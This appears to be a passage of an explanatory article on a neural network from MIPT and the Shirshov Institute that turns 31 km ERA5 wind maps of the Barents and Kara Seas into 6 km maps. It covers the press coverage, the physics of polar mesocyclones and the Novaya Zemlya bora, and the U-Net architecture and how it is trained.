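# The MIPT neural network for Arctic storms: how it works and what it can predict

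## What did MIPT announce in June 2026?

The MIPT neural network for Arctic storms turns coarse wind maps of the Barents and Kara Seas, north of European Russia and western Siberia, into maps about five times finer. Researchers at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), a technical university in Dolgoprudny, just outside Moscow, built it with colleagues at the Shirshov Institute of Oceanology, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Researchers train it by feeding it examples and adjusting those values until its outputs come close to the known answers.

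Two kinds of violent local weather threaten ships on the Northern Sea Route and offshore oil and gas platforms in these waters. Polar mesocyclones are small, short-lived cyclones that form over cold seas. The Novaya Zemlya bora is a cold wind that blows down from the ridge of the Novaya Zemlya islands to the Barents Sea. Rezvov, Krinitskiy and Gavrikov (2025) write that global weather data may not represent either of them reliably. Their paper, *Assessment of atmospheric dynamics based on neural network downscaling of near-surface wind*, is very probably the one the announcement is based on.

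MIPT's Center for Scientific Communication announced the algorithm, and Russian outlets had reported it by 11 June 2026. That day, Ferra.ru published a short version credited to the state news agency TASS, *В России создали ИИ для прогноза штормов в Арктике* (2026) ("Russia has created an AI to forecast storms in the Arctic"). TASS's English report of 15 June described the algorithm as a way to "predict accurately extreme weather events" across Russia's Arctic regions and as a tool for studying the storms and medium-sized vortices there.

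Most of the report consists of numbers. The algorithm takes data from a global weather archive, ERA5, which divides the world into squares 31 km across, and produces maps on a grid of 6 by 6 km. Training took 17 hours. The researchers then compared its results with those of WRF, a physics-based weather model, and found the quality "generally comparable". A year of wind fields took the network 10 minutes and WRF about 10 hours. TASS added that the network was particularly good with squalls and with wave heights in the Barents Sea, which would make it useful for storm warnings. (The wave heights in fact come from a separate wave model, which the researchers ran on the network's winds.)

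Mikhail Krinitskiy, who leads the work at MIPT, told the press office that his team had tracked vortices and compared their life-cycle statistics with a benchmark. In his view, this proved that the network "captures key properties of polar mesocyclones", including a realistic intensity. He named wind power and maritime safety as uses.

TASS did not report a lead time, the number of hours or days ahead for which a forecast holds. The network has no lead time because it adds detail to an existing map for a given hour and does not forecast later conditions.

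### Grids, reanalysis and downscaling

A computer weather map is a grid of points, each with a value for wind, temperature or pressure. The "five times" in the announcement comes from reducing the grid spacing, the distance between neighbouring points, from 31 km to 6 km. Because the points are closer together in both directions, the finer map has roughly 27 times as many. The region that Rezvov and colleagues chose measures about 1,260 by 1,680 km. It contains 58,800 points (210 by 280) at 6 km spacing, compared with some 2,200 at 31 km.

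The smallest storm a model can represent well is several times larger than its grid spacing, because it takes several grid points across a storm to capture its shape and strength.

ERA5 is a global reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather, made by the European weather centre ECMWF. It has a map for every hour since 1940. Measurements of the atmosphere leave large gaps, especially in the Arctic, where weather stations are few and unevenly spread. To fill the gaps, ECMWF runs one fixed version of its weather model through past decades and keeps correcting it towards the observations made at the time by stations, ships, balloons, aircraft and satellites. The result is a complete set of maps, with model estimates for the places where nobody took measurements.

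The 31 km figure is the grid spacing of the model that ECMWF used to make ERA5. In conference slides of July 2025, *Нейросетевое пространственное масштабирование полей приповерхностного ветра над Баренцевым и Карским морями* ("Neural-network spatial downscaling of near-surface wind fields over the Barents and Kara Seas"), Rezvov and Krinitskiy (2025) label their input "0.25°". The two figures are consistent because ECMWF also distributes ERA5 on a regular grid of 0.25° of latitude and longitude. Meridians converge towards the pole, so at 75° north the points on that grid are only about 7 km apart from west to east. The values at these points are interpolated, so they hold no more information than the original 31 km grid.

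WRF (Weather Research and Forecasting) is a regional weather model that American research institutions developed and scientists use worldwide. The user supplies the initial state of the atmosphere and the weather at the region's edges for the whole period. The program then uses the physical laws of moving air to calculate, in short time steps, how wind, temperature and pressure change throughout the region. WRF produces a forecast when the edge data come from a forecast, and a detailed reconstruction when they come from past weather. Rezvov and colleagues used a WRF reconstruction of 2015 to 2023 on a 6 km grid, with a map for every hour. Its starting and edge conditions came from the analyses of GFS, the American global forecasting system.

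Running a regional model inside coarser data in this way is called dynamical downscaling. Downscaling means deriving a detailed weather map from a coarse one for the same moment. In *A high-resolution hindcast of wind and waves for The North Sea*, which also covered the Norwegian and Barents Seas, Reistad, Breivik and colleagues (2011) downscaled ERA-40, an earlier ECMWF reanalysis. They ran a long series of short forecasts, each starting from a blend of ERA-40 and the previous forecast. This preserved the fine detail near the surface from one run to the next while keeping the large weather systems where ERA-40 had them. The resulting winds agreed clearly better with instrument and satellite measurements than ERA-40's did. The finer maps also showed polar lows, the stronger polar mesocyclones with surface winds above about 15 m/s, which ERA-40 was too coarse to resolve, but these lows were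 weaker and shorter-lived than in reality.

Statistical downscaling replaces the physical calculation with a rule derived from past data. Researchers collect pairs of coarse and fine maps for the same hours and fit a simple regression or a neural network that converts one into the other. They can then apply this rule to coarse maps that have no fine counterpart, using a small fraction of the computation that the physical calculation requires. But the rule inherits the errors of the fine maps used to fit it. MIPT's network uses this statistical approach with fine maps from WRF, so it approximates the results of dynamical downscaling.

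Members of the group had tried this before in the North Atlantic. In *Approximation of high-resolution surface wind speed in the North Atlantic* (2022), Rezvov, Krinitskiy and Gulev trained neural networks on a 40-year simulation of that ocean's weather. They did this, they wrote, because global models have low resolution and need a lot of computing power.

### The laboratory and its December announcement

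Krinitskiy (TASS spells the name Krinitsky) heads the Machine Learning for Earth Sciences laboratory at MIPT. In his slides *Foundation models of ocean and atmosphere in 2025*, he says the laboratory develops and analyses machine-learning algorithms for fundamental and applied problems in the Earth sciences. He is also a senior researcher in the Shirshov Institute's climate monitoring laboratory, according to the title page of another of his talks, *Обнаружение колец Ирмингера в высокоразрешенных данных моделирования океана* ("Detecting Irminger rings in high-resolution ocean model data").

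Vadim Rezvov, first author of the wind paper, also works at both institutions. Alexander Gavrikov, of the Shirshov Institute, had earlier studied how well WRF reproduces precipitation over the North Atlantic. The network's development was funded under an MIPT agreement, and the institute's state funding supported the assessment of its results. The network is therefore a joint project, though "MIPT's network" is a convenient label.

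The June announcement was the laboratory's second on Arctic winds in just over six months. TASS published *Newly-developed AI system forecasts extreme winds in Arctic* on 3 December 2025, and www1.ru's *MIPT Creates Neural Network That Predicts Strong Winds in the Arctic* (2025) reported the same news. In the December coverage, Krinitskiy said the network produced a detailed forecast for the Barents and Kara Seas "more than 50 times faster" than physical models, with little loss of quality. The researchers had trained it on WRF results for 2015–2021 and compared its output for 2022 and 2023 with WRF, ERA5 and what TASS called real data. TASS reported that the network had reproduced the Novaya Zemlya bora and that its vortices almost completely matched those of WRF.

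Both texts called the results forecasts, but the December one was more accurate in one respect. It described a system "capable of detailing data from global meteorological services", which is a fair summary of downscaling.

### The paper behind the numbers

TASS did not name a scientific publication in either report, but the figures in both match the peer-reviewed paper by Rezvov, Krinitskiy and Gavrikov, which the *Journal of Oceanological Research* published in Russian on 30 June 2025.

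| | TASS, June 2026 | TASS, December 2025 | Rezvov and colleagues, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Russian Arctic; Barents Sea for waves | Barents and Kara Seas | Barents and Kara Seas |
| Input | ERA5, 31 km | data from global weather services | ERA5, spacing not given |
| Output grid | 6 km | not given | 6 km |
| Reference | WRF | WRF | WRF |
| Training years | not given; ERA5 "for the recent eight decades" | 2015–2021 | 2015–2021 |
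| Training time | 17 hours | not given | about 17 hours |
| One year of winds | 10 minutes, against about 10 hours | "more than 50 times faster" | about 10 minutes, against about 10 hours |
| Phenomena | mesocyclones, squalls, waves | vortices, bora | mesocyclones, bora, waves |

The link is therefore inferred from matching numbers, but the inference is strong. Many regional models use a grid of about 6 km, so that match alone would be weak evidence, but another experiment would be unlikely to share the 17 hours of training, the 10 minutes and the 10 hours as well. The paper also connects the two announcements, since it contains both the training years given in December and the timings given in June. MIPT probably publicised the same network twice. The only number not in the paper is 31 km, the usual figure for ERA5's resolution, which a press officer could have added.

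The match does not rule out a later version of the network with nearly the same timings. The group continued to work on the subject and submitted a companion paper in English, "AI-based spatial downscaling of surface wind fields over the Barents and Kara Seas", to the *Moscow University Physics Bulletin*. Yu. V. Vladimirova, the head of the journal's editorial office, confirmed to Rezvov that it would appear in a 2025 special issue on deep learning in computational physics.

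The programme of a joint meeting of Japanese and American geoscientists at Makuhari Messe, near Tokyo, listed an invited talk for 24 May 2026, three weeks before the June announcement. The talk was Rezvov, Krinitskiy and colleagues (2026), *Neural Network Based Reconstruction of Mesoscale Atmospheric Dynamics*. Mesoscale weather systems are from a few kilometres to several hundred kilometres across. The talk's fourth author, Vasilisa Koshkina, had worked with Gavrikov on automatically detecting vortices and the bora. New results from that work may have prompted the June announcement, but the TASS report can be explained without them, because the 2025 paper already includes the vortex tracking that Krinitskiy spoke about.

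### Where the June report misleads

If the paper is the source, three things in the June report need correcting. The first is what the network learned from. Rezvov and colleagues trained it on pairs of maps for the same hour, with the ERA5 map as the input and the WRF map as the answer. All the fine detail the network learned to add comes from the WRF maps, because ERA5 has no 6 km winds. TASS wrote in one paragraph that the network had trained on "results from similar supercomputer calculations" and in the next that it used ERA5. Ferra.ru left out the supercomputer calculations, which gives the impression that 17 hours of training on ERA5 alone were enough to produce 6 km maps.

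The "eight decades" refers to the length of the ERA5 archive. The researchers trained the network on seven years of data, from January 2015 to December 2021, or about 61,000 hourly pairs. They used 2022 to check the network during development and 2023 for the final test. The trained network could process any hour of ERA5 back to 1940, and for climate research that may turn out to be its most valuable use, but Rezvov and colleagues applied it only to 2015–2023.

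TASS also wrote that the researchers had compared the AI's results with "accurate data" from WRF. WRF output is a simulation. It starts from an analysis of real observations and follows the large-scale weather fairly closely, but its 6 km winds are not measurements, and the model can put a gust in the wrong place or miss it. So "generally comparable" quality means the network's maps resemble WRF's simulated ones. Rezvov and colleagues also made a few comparisons with instruments, using two weather stations during one storm in February 2022 and two wave recorders in the autumn of 2020.

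## Why do global weather data miss small Arctic storms?

The network is useful only if ERA5 leaves out something that matters. The most likely omissions are polar mesocyclones and the Novaya Zemlya bora, which are both small and arise where very cold air meets much warmer open water.

### How a polar mesocyclone forms

In winter, sea ice separates the air from the relatively warm water below, and the air becomes very cold and dry. A northerly wind can then carry it out over open sea. In the Barents Sea this usually happens after a large cyclone has passed, according to a 2013 review by Lutsenko and Lagun of the Arctic and Antarctic Research Institute in St Petersburg, *Полярные мезомасштабные циклоны в атмосфере над Баренцевым и Карским морями* ("Polar mesoscale cyclones in the atmosphere over the Barents and Kara Seas"). They write that a mesocyclone needs a difference of about 20 °C between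 air and water.

The sea heats this air from below and adds water vapour to it. *Thermodynamic and cloud evolution in a cold air outbreak* tracked a mass of cold air as it left the ice on 1 April 2022. Near the surface, just past the ice edge, the air warmed by more than 6 °C an hour at its fastest and gained more than 0.3 g of water vapour per kilogram each hour. Clouds began to form soon afterwards.

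Warm, moist air beneath cold air is unstable, so it rises. This is called convection. As the air rises, its water vapour condenses into cloud and releases heat, which makes the air rise further and lowers the pressure at the surface.

Convection alone produces snow showers, but for a cyclone to develop, the air must also start to rotate. Lutsenko and Lagun describe several ways this can happen. Along the ice edge, cold air lies next to mild air, and a small wave in the boundary between them can grow into a vortex by drawing energy from the temperature contrast. Winds of different speeds blowing next to each other can also roll up into small vortices. An intense storm also seems to need a pool of air colder than −40 °C at a height of about 5 km.

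Air flowing towards the centre of a weak cyclone feeds the convection there, which deepens the cyclone. Meteorologists first proposed this feedback for tropical cyclones. Lutsenko and Lagun mention the view that it contributes to polar storms but is not their main cause. A polar storm's main source of energy is heat and moisture from the sea, so it weakens quickly when it reaches land or ice.

Rezvov and colleagues count a storm as a polar low if it has surface winds above 15 m/s, measures less than 1,000 km across, and lies over the sea on the polar side of the main boundary between cold and milder air. Most polar lows are far smaller than 1,000 km. Lutsenko and Lagun catalogued 491 cloud vortices from daily satellite images and found that sizes of 50 to 200 km were the most common in the seas between Greenland and Novaya Zemlya. Comma-shaped vortices averaged 176 km and spirals 283 km.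 These figures measure the cloud rather than the area of strong wind. In one storm over the Barents Sea, satellite radar showed winds of 25–35 m/s in an area of only about 50 by 100 km.

The storms are also brief. They form in 3–6 hours and last 6–36 hours, according to Yulia Levkovskaya's 2024 slides *Применение методов машинного обучения для идентификации полярных мезомасштабных циклонов* ("Applying machine-learning methods to identify polar mesoscale cyclones"). Of the 61 storms in an older set that Lutsenko and Lagun cite, 49 lasted less than a day and only one lasted more than two days. In a separate set of 203 intense storms, winds were typically 18–25 m/s, with a maximum of 35 m/s.

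The main danger to a ship is how suddenly these storms arrive. Lutsenko and Lagun describe an icebreaking vessel that was near the ice edge in clear, cold weather with a light northerly wind when dense cloud quickly moved in. The wind turned south-westerly and rose to 32 m/s, and the waves reached 9 m. Heavy snow cut visibility, and a thick layer of ice built up on the deck.

Still, the same authors warn against exaggerating the threat. In the cold season, polar mesocyclones appear over the Barents Sea on only one or two days a month. Their small size and short life usually limit the waves, and ordinary large cyclones can bring harsher, longer-lasting weather. In *Многолетний режим экстремальных значений скорости ветра в Баренцевом и Карском морях* ("Long-term regime of extreme winds in the Barents and Kara Seas"), Surkova, Sokolova and Chichev (2015) used a coarse reanalysis of 1950–2012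 to find the strongest wind each day anywhere in a large area of open Barents Sea. In January this daily maximum averaged 16.5 m/s, which is above the threshold for a polar low. A data set without small storms can therefore still give a fair picture of how windy the region is, even though it doesn't show the individual storms that ships may meet.

### The Novaya Zemlya bora

Novaya Zemlya is a long, mountainous archipelago with the Barents Sea to its west and the Kara Sea to its east. In winter, ice covers almost all of the Kara Sea, and the air near its surface is 5–15 °C colder than over the Barents Sea, which Atlantic water keeps largely free of ice. The air over the ice is also stable because the coldest, heaviest air lies at the bottom and tends to sink back if pushed upwards.

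Rezvov and colleagues give the usual short description, in which an easterly wind carries this cold air over the ridge and down to the warmer Barents Sea. Efimov and Komarovskaya (2017), in *Formation of the Novaya Zemlya bora*, studied the process in more detail by simulating several episodes with WRF on grids as fine as 1 km. On 6 December 2014, a south-easterly wind blew towards mountains more than 1 km high. The lowest, coldest air could not climb them, so it piled up against the eastern slope and flowed along the coast at 6–10 m/s. Air from higher up crossed the crest. A turbulent layer formed above the western slope, and beneath it the air sped up into the bora, a shallow jet that ran down the slope to the sea.

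Whether the ridge blocks the wind depends roughly on the Froude number:

Fr = U / (N × h)

Here U is the wind speed, h is the height of the mountains and N is the stability frequency, which is higher when the air resists lifting more strongly. Stable air can flow freely over the ridge only when Fr is greater than 1, which means U must exceed N × h. In the December case N was between 0.025 and 0.085 per second in the lowest kilometre, so the wind would have needed a speed of at least 25 m/s to cross a ridge 1,000 m high. Efimov and Komarovskaya also simulated a westerly wind in January 2008, when the air arriving from the open Barents Sea had an N of 0.010–0.013 per second. By the same calculation, that air needed a speed of 10–13 m/s to cross the ridge, and in the simulation it passed over the mountains without forming a jet. The formula is approximate because wind and stability both change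 with height.

Because the blocking keeps the coldest air on the eastern side, the air near the western shore is 8–20 °C warmer than air at the same height over the Kara Sea. The bora therefore may not feel cold by local standards. Scientists quoted in Arctic.ru's *Polar bear experts on Novaya Zemlya observe bora* (2019) said that it lowers the temperature when the wind comes from the north-east and raises it when the wind comes from the south-east, and that its gusts can reach 60 m/s. Surkova and colleagues give a wind speed of 40 m/s. The two figures are compatible because a gust lasts only seconds and can far exceed the average wind.

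Koshkina, Gavrikov and Tilinina (2024) point out in *Automatic identification of the Novaya Zemlya bora wind* that winds of this strength endanger port buildings and shipping. The worst winds blow only in a narrow strip along the western slope and the adjacent sea.

### What a 31 km grid can show

Each value in a reanalysis represents an average over a grid cell, which mixes the strongest winds with the weaker ones around them. The average comma-shaped mesocyclone is 176 km wide, or less than six ERA5 cells, and a 50 by 100 km area of extreme wind is about two cells by three. On the 6 km grid of the WRF simulation, the same area is about 8 cells by 17.

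Six cells are too few for a weather model to reproduce a small cyclone reliably. The model calculates how the air moves from the differences between neighbouring points, and these differences become inaccurate when a feature is only a few points wide. Models also smooth out the finest detail to keep the calculation stable. A storm close to the smallest size a model can represent comes out too weak or does not develop at all.

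The limit depends on the model. In *Рецензия № 2 на статью «Оценка динамики атмосферы по результатам нейросетевого масштабирования»* ("Review No. 2 of the article…", June 2025), an anonymous reviewer of the MIPT paper cited a global model with a grid spacing of about 16 km that can describe features of about 120 km, or 7.5 times the spacing. The same ratio gives about 230 km for ERA5 and 45 km for the WRF simulation. Reistad and colleagues used a more generous rule of two to four times the smallest scale in the model. Four times the grid spacing is about 125 km for ERA5 and 25 km for WRF. Both rules are rough, but by either one, many polar mesocyclones are too small for ERA5 and large enough for WRF.

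The grid also flattens mountains. Køltzow, Schyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Value of the Copernicus Arctic Regional Reanalysis (CARRA) in representing near-surface temperature*, compared ERA5 with weather stations in northern Scandinavia and on Svalbard. At ten mountain stations, ERA5's land height differed from the real height by an average of 278 m, and its winds were 3–4 m/s too weak. None of these stations is on Novaya Zemlya, but the Froude number suggests that a lower ridge there (a smaller h) would let weaker winds cross. Less air would then pile up on the eastern side, and the jet on the western side should be weaker. Coasts cause a similar problem because a single cell may contain both rough land and smooth sea, so Surkova and colleagues restricted their study to open water.

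Even a 3 km grid may be too coarse to capture the bora's peak winds. In Efimov and Komarovskaya's simulation of 6 December 2014, the strongest surface winds were somewhat over 24 m/s on the 3 km grid and up to 35 m/s on the 1 km grid. The MIPT network learned from WRF winds on a 6 km grid, which probably also understate the strongest gusts on the slope.

Observations are also scarce, and a reanalysis can correct a missing storm only if there are measurements of it. Lutsenko and Lagun describe a mesocyclone over the Barents Sea that did not appear on surface maps of pressure and temperature, although satellite radar indicated winds of 30–35 m/s. Vortices less than 100 km across often do not appear on pressure maps. ECMWF does not use wind measurements from land stations in ERA5. Between observations, the model has to produce the storm on a grid that may be too coarse for it.

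To estimate how much error comes from averaging, Køltzow and colleagues compared pairs of stations 10–30 km apart. The differences within each pair show how far a single station can depart from even a perfect average over an ERA5 cell. By this estimate, averaging accounts for as much as 60–70% of ERA5's wind error at stations. A finer grid could remove some of that error, but better physics or more observations would not.

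### What earlier comparisons found

The clearest count of missed cyclones is for ERA-40, an older reanalysis with a grid spacing of about 125 km. Condron and colleagues (2005), as summarised by Reistad and colleagues, ran an automatic cyclone detector on ERA-40 and compared the results with cyclones visible in satellite images of the north-east Atlantic. ERA-40 contained 80% of the cyclones larger than 500 km, about 40% of those around 250 km and about 20% of those around 100 km. These percentages do not apply to ERA5, whose grid is four times finer, but any reanalysis would be expected to miss many more cyclones as their size nears the smallest it can resolve.

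Varentsov, Verezemskaya and colleagues (2016) examined individual storms in *Оценка качества воспроизведения полярных мезоциклонов* ("Assessing how well polar mesocyclones are reproduced"). They compared winds from four reanalyses and a regional model, COSMO-CLM, with satellite measurements. They ran the regional model at a spacing of 11 km inside ERA-Interim, the ECMWF reanalysis that came between ERA-40 and ERA5. In late March 2013 there were three mesocyclones over the Norwegian and Barents Seas at the same time. ERA-Interim showed the largest in the right place but with much weaker winds than the real ones, and it missed the other two entirely. The regional model reproduced all three, with winds that were about right in the largest and somewhat too weak in the others.

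However, the regional model moved one of the storms away too early and created another that did not appear in the satellite data. Its wind speeds, compared point by point, were no more accurate than ERA-Interim's and sometimes less. Detailed maps often have this problem. If a model puts a real storm 50 km from its true position, it is wrong both where the storm was and where it put the storm, while a smooth map without any storm is wrong only where the storm was. The regional model did better than ERA-Interim when Varentsov and colleagues compared the maximum wind and the total area of strong wind, which do not depend on the storm's exact position.

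Size also mattered in their other cases. In October 2007, an unusually large mesocyclone crossed the Laptev Sea, east of the Kara Sea. All the reanalyses showed it fairly well, though they underestimated the wind at its peak.

Even a model with a finer grid can fail to reproduce a polar low's full development. Reistad and colleagues tested their 10–11 km downscaling of ERA-40 on three polar lows with observed winds of 23–26 m/s. In each case a low appeared for a while, with winds up to 6 m/s stronger than in ERA-40, which had no low, but none developed fully. The researchers attributed this to restarting the model every few hours from a blend that included ERA-40. A vortex 50–100 km across would begin to form, then almost disappear at the next restart.

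They suggested spectral nudging as a possible remedy. This technique runs the regional model without restarts and continually adjusts only the large weather systems towards the coarse data, so the small ones can develop freely. When Varentsov and colleagues switched it off to test its effect, the largest storm of March 2013 travelled towards Svalbard instead of Norway, and the other observed storms never formed. Rezvov and colleagues used spectral nudging in their WRF simulation for systems larger than 500 km. Their simulation therefore avoids the main weakness of the Norwegian one, but its polar lows may still be inaccurate.

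The best measurements of ERA5's own errors come from Køltzow and colleagues. They started from a list of 341 polar lows from 1998 to 2019 and compared ERA5's winds with readings from Norwegian coastal stations near the storms' centres. ERA5's winds were 2–3 m/s too weak. The Copernicus Arctic Regional Reanalysis (CARRA), which runs a regional model inside ERA5 on a 2.5 km grid and adds more local observations, had only a slight error that was not statistically significant. Because CARRA differs from ERA5 in more than its grid, the whole improvement cannot be attributed to resolution. The comparison covers only storms that came close to the coast.

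An error of 2–3 m/s can matter a lot to a ship. In freezing weather, strong wind and waves throw up spray that freezes to the hull and deck, and enough ice can capsize a vessel. Køltzow and colleagues fed wind and temperature from each reanalysis into a ship-icing model and compared the results with those from station measurements. The model identified 33% of icing occurrences with ERA5 and 55% with CARRA. When they kept ERA5's temperature but used the measured wind, the figure rose to 88%. Most of ERA5's shortfall therefore came from its wind, the variable that MIPT's network refines.

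CARRA covers the Barents Sea, so a detailed reanalysis that includes observations already exists for part of the network's region. It provides a map every three hours from the early 1990s onward. In October 2025 ECMWF's *New dataset published in CDS* (2025) announced daily and monthly CARRA summaries and said that the first part of CARRA2, a successor covering the whole Arctic, would follow very soon. ERA5 starts half a century earlier than CARRA, but no reanalysis as detailed as CARRA covers those decades.

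The evidence on the bora is more favourable to ERA5. Koshkina and colleagues, including Gavrikov, a co-author of the MIPT paper, wrote an algorithm to find bora episodes and applied it to ERA5 and a high-resolution WRF simulation of 2015–2023. They analysed about 220 events. The general climate of the bora was similar in both data sets, but the episodes were stronger and lasted longer in WRF. ERA5 evidently contains enough of the large-scale wind and of the ridge to show when a bora is blowing, but not its full force. However, the study cannot establish which data set is closer to the real wind. Rezvov and colleagues made a similar comparison for vortices in general.

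### The objection from finer global models

In their first draft, Rezvov and colleagues wrote that global models predict extreme mesoscale weather poorly. The reviewer called this wrong and told them to read the literature more carefully. The reviewer cited the model with 16 km spacing and a study by Stoll and colleagues (2020), which analysed a well-observed polar low with both a regional and a global weather model.

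In the published paper, the authors concede that high-resolution models, including global ones, can reproduce polar mesocyclones, and say only that low-resolution global reanalyses may not represent them reliably enough. This narrower claim is better because one well-observed storm and an estimate of the smallest feature a model can represent show that global coverage is not itself an obstacle, although they don't show what share of polar lows a global model captures. ERA5 is limited by its age. ECMWF built it on the version of its model used for forecasts in 2016, and ran it at 31 km because a reanalysis of many decades on a finer grid would have taken too much computing. Added detail is therefore needed most for past weather, and less for present-day forecasts as global models become finer.

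## How does the network turn a coarse wind map into a detailed one?

The network works on one hour at a time. At 08:00 UTC on 15 February 2022, for example, a polar mesocyclone lay over the Barents Sea while the bora blew off Novaya Zemlya. To make the 6 km wind map for that hour, the network uses ERA5's maps for 08:00 and nothing from 07:00 or 09:00, so it has no information about how the storm had been moving.

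### Seven maps on a finer grid

Rezvov and colleagues take seven fields from ERA5. Four are the eastward and northward wind components at 10 m above the surface and at the height where air pressure is 850 hectopascals (hPa), roughly 1 to 1.5 km. The other three are air temperature at 2 m, sea-level pressure and sea surface temperature. Users want the 10 m wind. The team includes the 850 hPa wind mainly because they later search it for vortices, which surface friction distorts less at that height.

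In *Рецензия № 2*, the journal's second reviewer asked why the team had chosen two temperatures that largely rise and fall together, and not the air temperature at 850 hPa. The team replied that the sharpest contrast in a bora is between the near-surface air and the sea. They added that, because the flow is so shallow, its effect on temperature might appear late at 850 hPa or not at all. Sea ice is not among the seven fields, although the ice edge matters to both kinds of storm. The temperature fields probably contain much of this information, since winter air is far colder over ice than over open water.

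The first step is bilinear interpolation, which gives each point of the 6 km grid a weighted average of the four ERA5 values around it. For example, a point a quarter of the way from a value of 10 m/s to one of 14 m/s gets 11 m/s. This produces seven smooth maps of 210 by 280 points, which hold no more information than the ERA5 grid.

Next, the program rescales each field by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Pressure varies around 1,000 hPa and wind around a few metres per second, so without this step, how much each field counted would depend on its units. The team calculated one mean and one standard deviation per field from the ERA5 and WRF data together, which puts the input and the target on the same scale.

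ERA5's low-level winds jump slightly at 09:00 and 21:00 UTC every day. Rezvov and colleagues used the ERA5 reanalysis as input, so the network carries these jumps into its detailed map. In *A comparative study of convolutional neural network models for wind field downscaling*, Höhlein, Kern and colleagues (2020) avoided the jumps by using short forecasts started from ERA5's conditions instead.

### Inside the U-Net

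The network is a U-Net, a design that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox published in 2015 for marking out structures in medical images. Its basic operation is convolution. The program places a small grid of weights, the kernel, over one patch of a map, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the kernel one point along and repeats until it has covered the map. For example, a kernel with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right gives zero in a uniform wind and a large value where the wind strengthens sharply from west to east. Training sets the weights in the network's kernels.

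Because the network applies one kernel across the entire map, it needs far fewer weights than if each point had its own set. Höhlein and colleagues note that this also makes it less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

Between convolutions, the network applies a simple non-linear function to every number. The first two layers use ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and later blocks use Mish, a smoother function of similar shape. Without these functions, the convolutions would amount to one big weighted sum, and doubling the wind everywhere would double its contribution to the output. The network needs the non-linearity to imitate the bora, because whether air crosses the ridge depends on a threshold in wind speed and stability.

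The first half of the U-Net, the encoder, has four blocks. Each block applies three layers of 3 by 3 kernels and then max pooling, which keeps only the largest value from each small square of points. If the squares are 2 by 2, the usual choice, the maps shrink from 210 by 280 points to 105 by 140, then 52 by 70, 26 by 35 and 13 by 17. As the maps shrink, their number grows, so the network records more features at each remaining point.

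Pooling lets small kernels cover large areas. On the full-size maps, a 3 by 3 kernel covers 18 km. On the smallest maps, neighbouring points are about 96 km apart, so the same kernel covers nearly 300 km, enough for an average mesocyclone and some of its surroundings. A central block, called the bottleneck, processes these maps.

The second half, the decoder, also has four blocks, each with three convolution layers, and enlarges the maps by bilinear interpolation. Interpolation alone cannot restore the detail lost in pooling. For example, a value on a 13 by 17 map might show a strong wind gradient somewhere in a 96 km square, but not on which side. Skip connections copy the encoder's maps of each size directly to the decoder block that works at that size, so the decoder has both the broad pattern from the bottleneck and the exact positions from the encoder. A last convolution reduces the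 many internal maps to the seven required.

Skip connections also make a deep network easier to train. During training, the signal used to adjust each layer travels backwards from the output and can fade almost to nothing before it reaches the first layers, so the connections help by giving it a shorter route.

The number of weights in the finished network is unknown. The second reviewer asked for it, but the published paper gives only other settings. The best network of Höhlein and colleagues, also a U-Net, had about 37 million weights, and one that the Moscow team built in 2021 had 72 million, so tens of millions is a reasonable guess.

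### Learning the difference

The network does not draw the detailed wind map from scratch. Its output is a correction, which the program adds to the interpolated ERA5 map:

y* = x + f(x, θ)

Here x is the set of interpolated ERA5 fields, f is the network, θ is its weights, y* is the finished result, and y is the WRF simulation for the same hour. Training adjusts θ to bring f(x, θ) as close as possible to y − x, the difference between WRF and ERA5.

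The example below uses invented numbers for a single point just off the western shore of Novaya Zemlya during a bora. A negative eastward wind blows towards the west.

| Invented values, m/s | Eastward wind | Northward wind | Wind speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated ERA5, x | −12.0 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| WRF, y | −19.0 | 2.0 | 19.1 |
| Difference to learn, y − x | −7.0 | −1.0 | |
| Network's correction, f(x, θ) | −5.5 | −0.6 | |
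| Result, y* | −17.5 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

The correction reduces the error in the eastward wind from 7.0 to 1.5 m/s. The actual calculation uses rescaled values, but ERA5 and WRF are rescaled with the same mean and standard deviation, so the mean cancels out in the difference between them. With a standard deviation of 7 m/s, the difference of −7.0 m/s becomes −1.

This arrangement gives the network a good starting point. If it outputs zero everywhere, the result is interpolated ERA5, which already has the large weather systems roughly right, so the network can use all its capacity to add what is missing. Höhlein and colleagues built their best network the same way, adding its output to an interpolated wind map.

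### Three ways to measure the error

Training needs a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the network is. Rezvov and colleagues start from the mean squared error of each field k, averaged over all 58,800 points:

MSE_k = average of (y_k − x_k − f_k)²

They trained three versions of the network, which differ only in how they combine these errors.

The first version, MSE-all, uses all seven fields. It treats the seven errors as the components of a vector and takes the vector's length:

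L = √(MSE_1² + MSE_2² + … + MSE_7²)

Squaring the errors a second time gives extra weight to the field with the largest error. For two fields with errors of 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 0.316, almost all of it due to the first field. Much of this version's training goes toward temperature and pressure, although the network isn't needed for those.

MSE-UV850 measures error only in the four wind components, two at 10 m and two at 850 hPa, while MSE-UV uses only the two at 10 m. The network still receives all seven fields, but neither version trains it to match WRF's temperature and pressure, and its outputs for those fields were worse than plain interpolation. MSE-UV850 gave the smallest wind errors, even at 10 m, and the team used it for the later tests. It also appears in the training diagram in Rezvov and Krinitskiy's July 2025 slides.

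All three losses favour blurred predictions because they square errors. Suppose ERA5 shows that a narrow squall, 8 m/s stronger than its surroundings, is at one of two points, with equal probability. Adding 8 m/s at one point and nothing at the other is either exactly right or wrong by 8 m/s at both, so the expected squared error per point is 32. Adding 4 m/s at both is always wrong by 4 m/s at each point, which gives a squared error of only 16. Höhlein and colleagues describe underestimated extreme winds as a common problem of models that minimise squared error. The network will probably sharpen detail that the coarse map determines, such as the effect of a fixed coastline, and smooth out detail that the map does not determine, such as the exact position of a small vortex.

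### Adjusting the weights

For each batch of training maps, the program calculates the loss and then its slope with respect to every weight, which shows whether raising that weight slightly would make the loss larger or smaller. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The Moscow team used Adam, a standard method for choosing the size of these steps. Leaving aside a small adjustment in the early steps, its rule is:

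new θ = θ − η × m / (√v + ε)

For each weight, m is a running average of recent slopes, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The learning rate, η, began at 0.0001. A weight whose slope keeps the same sign moves by about η at each update, while one whose slope keeps changing sign hardly moves.

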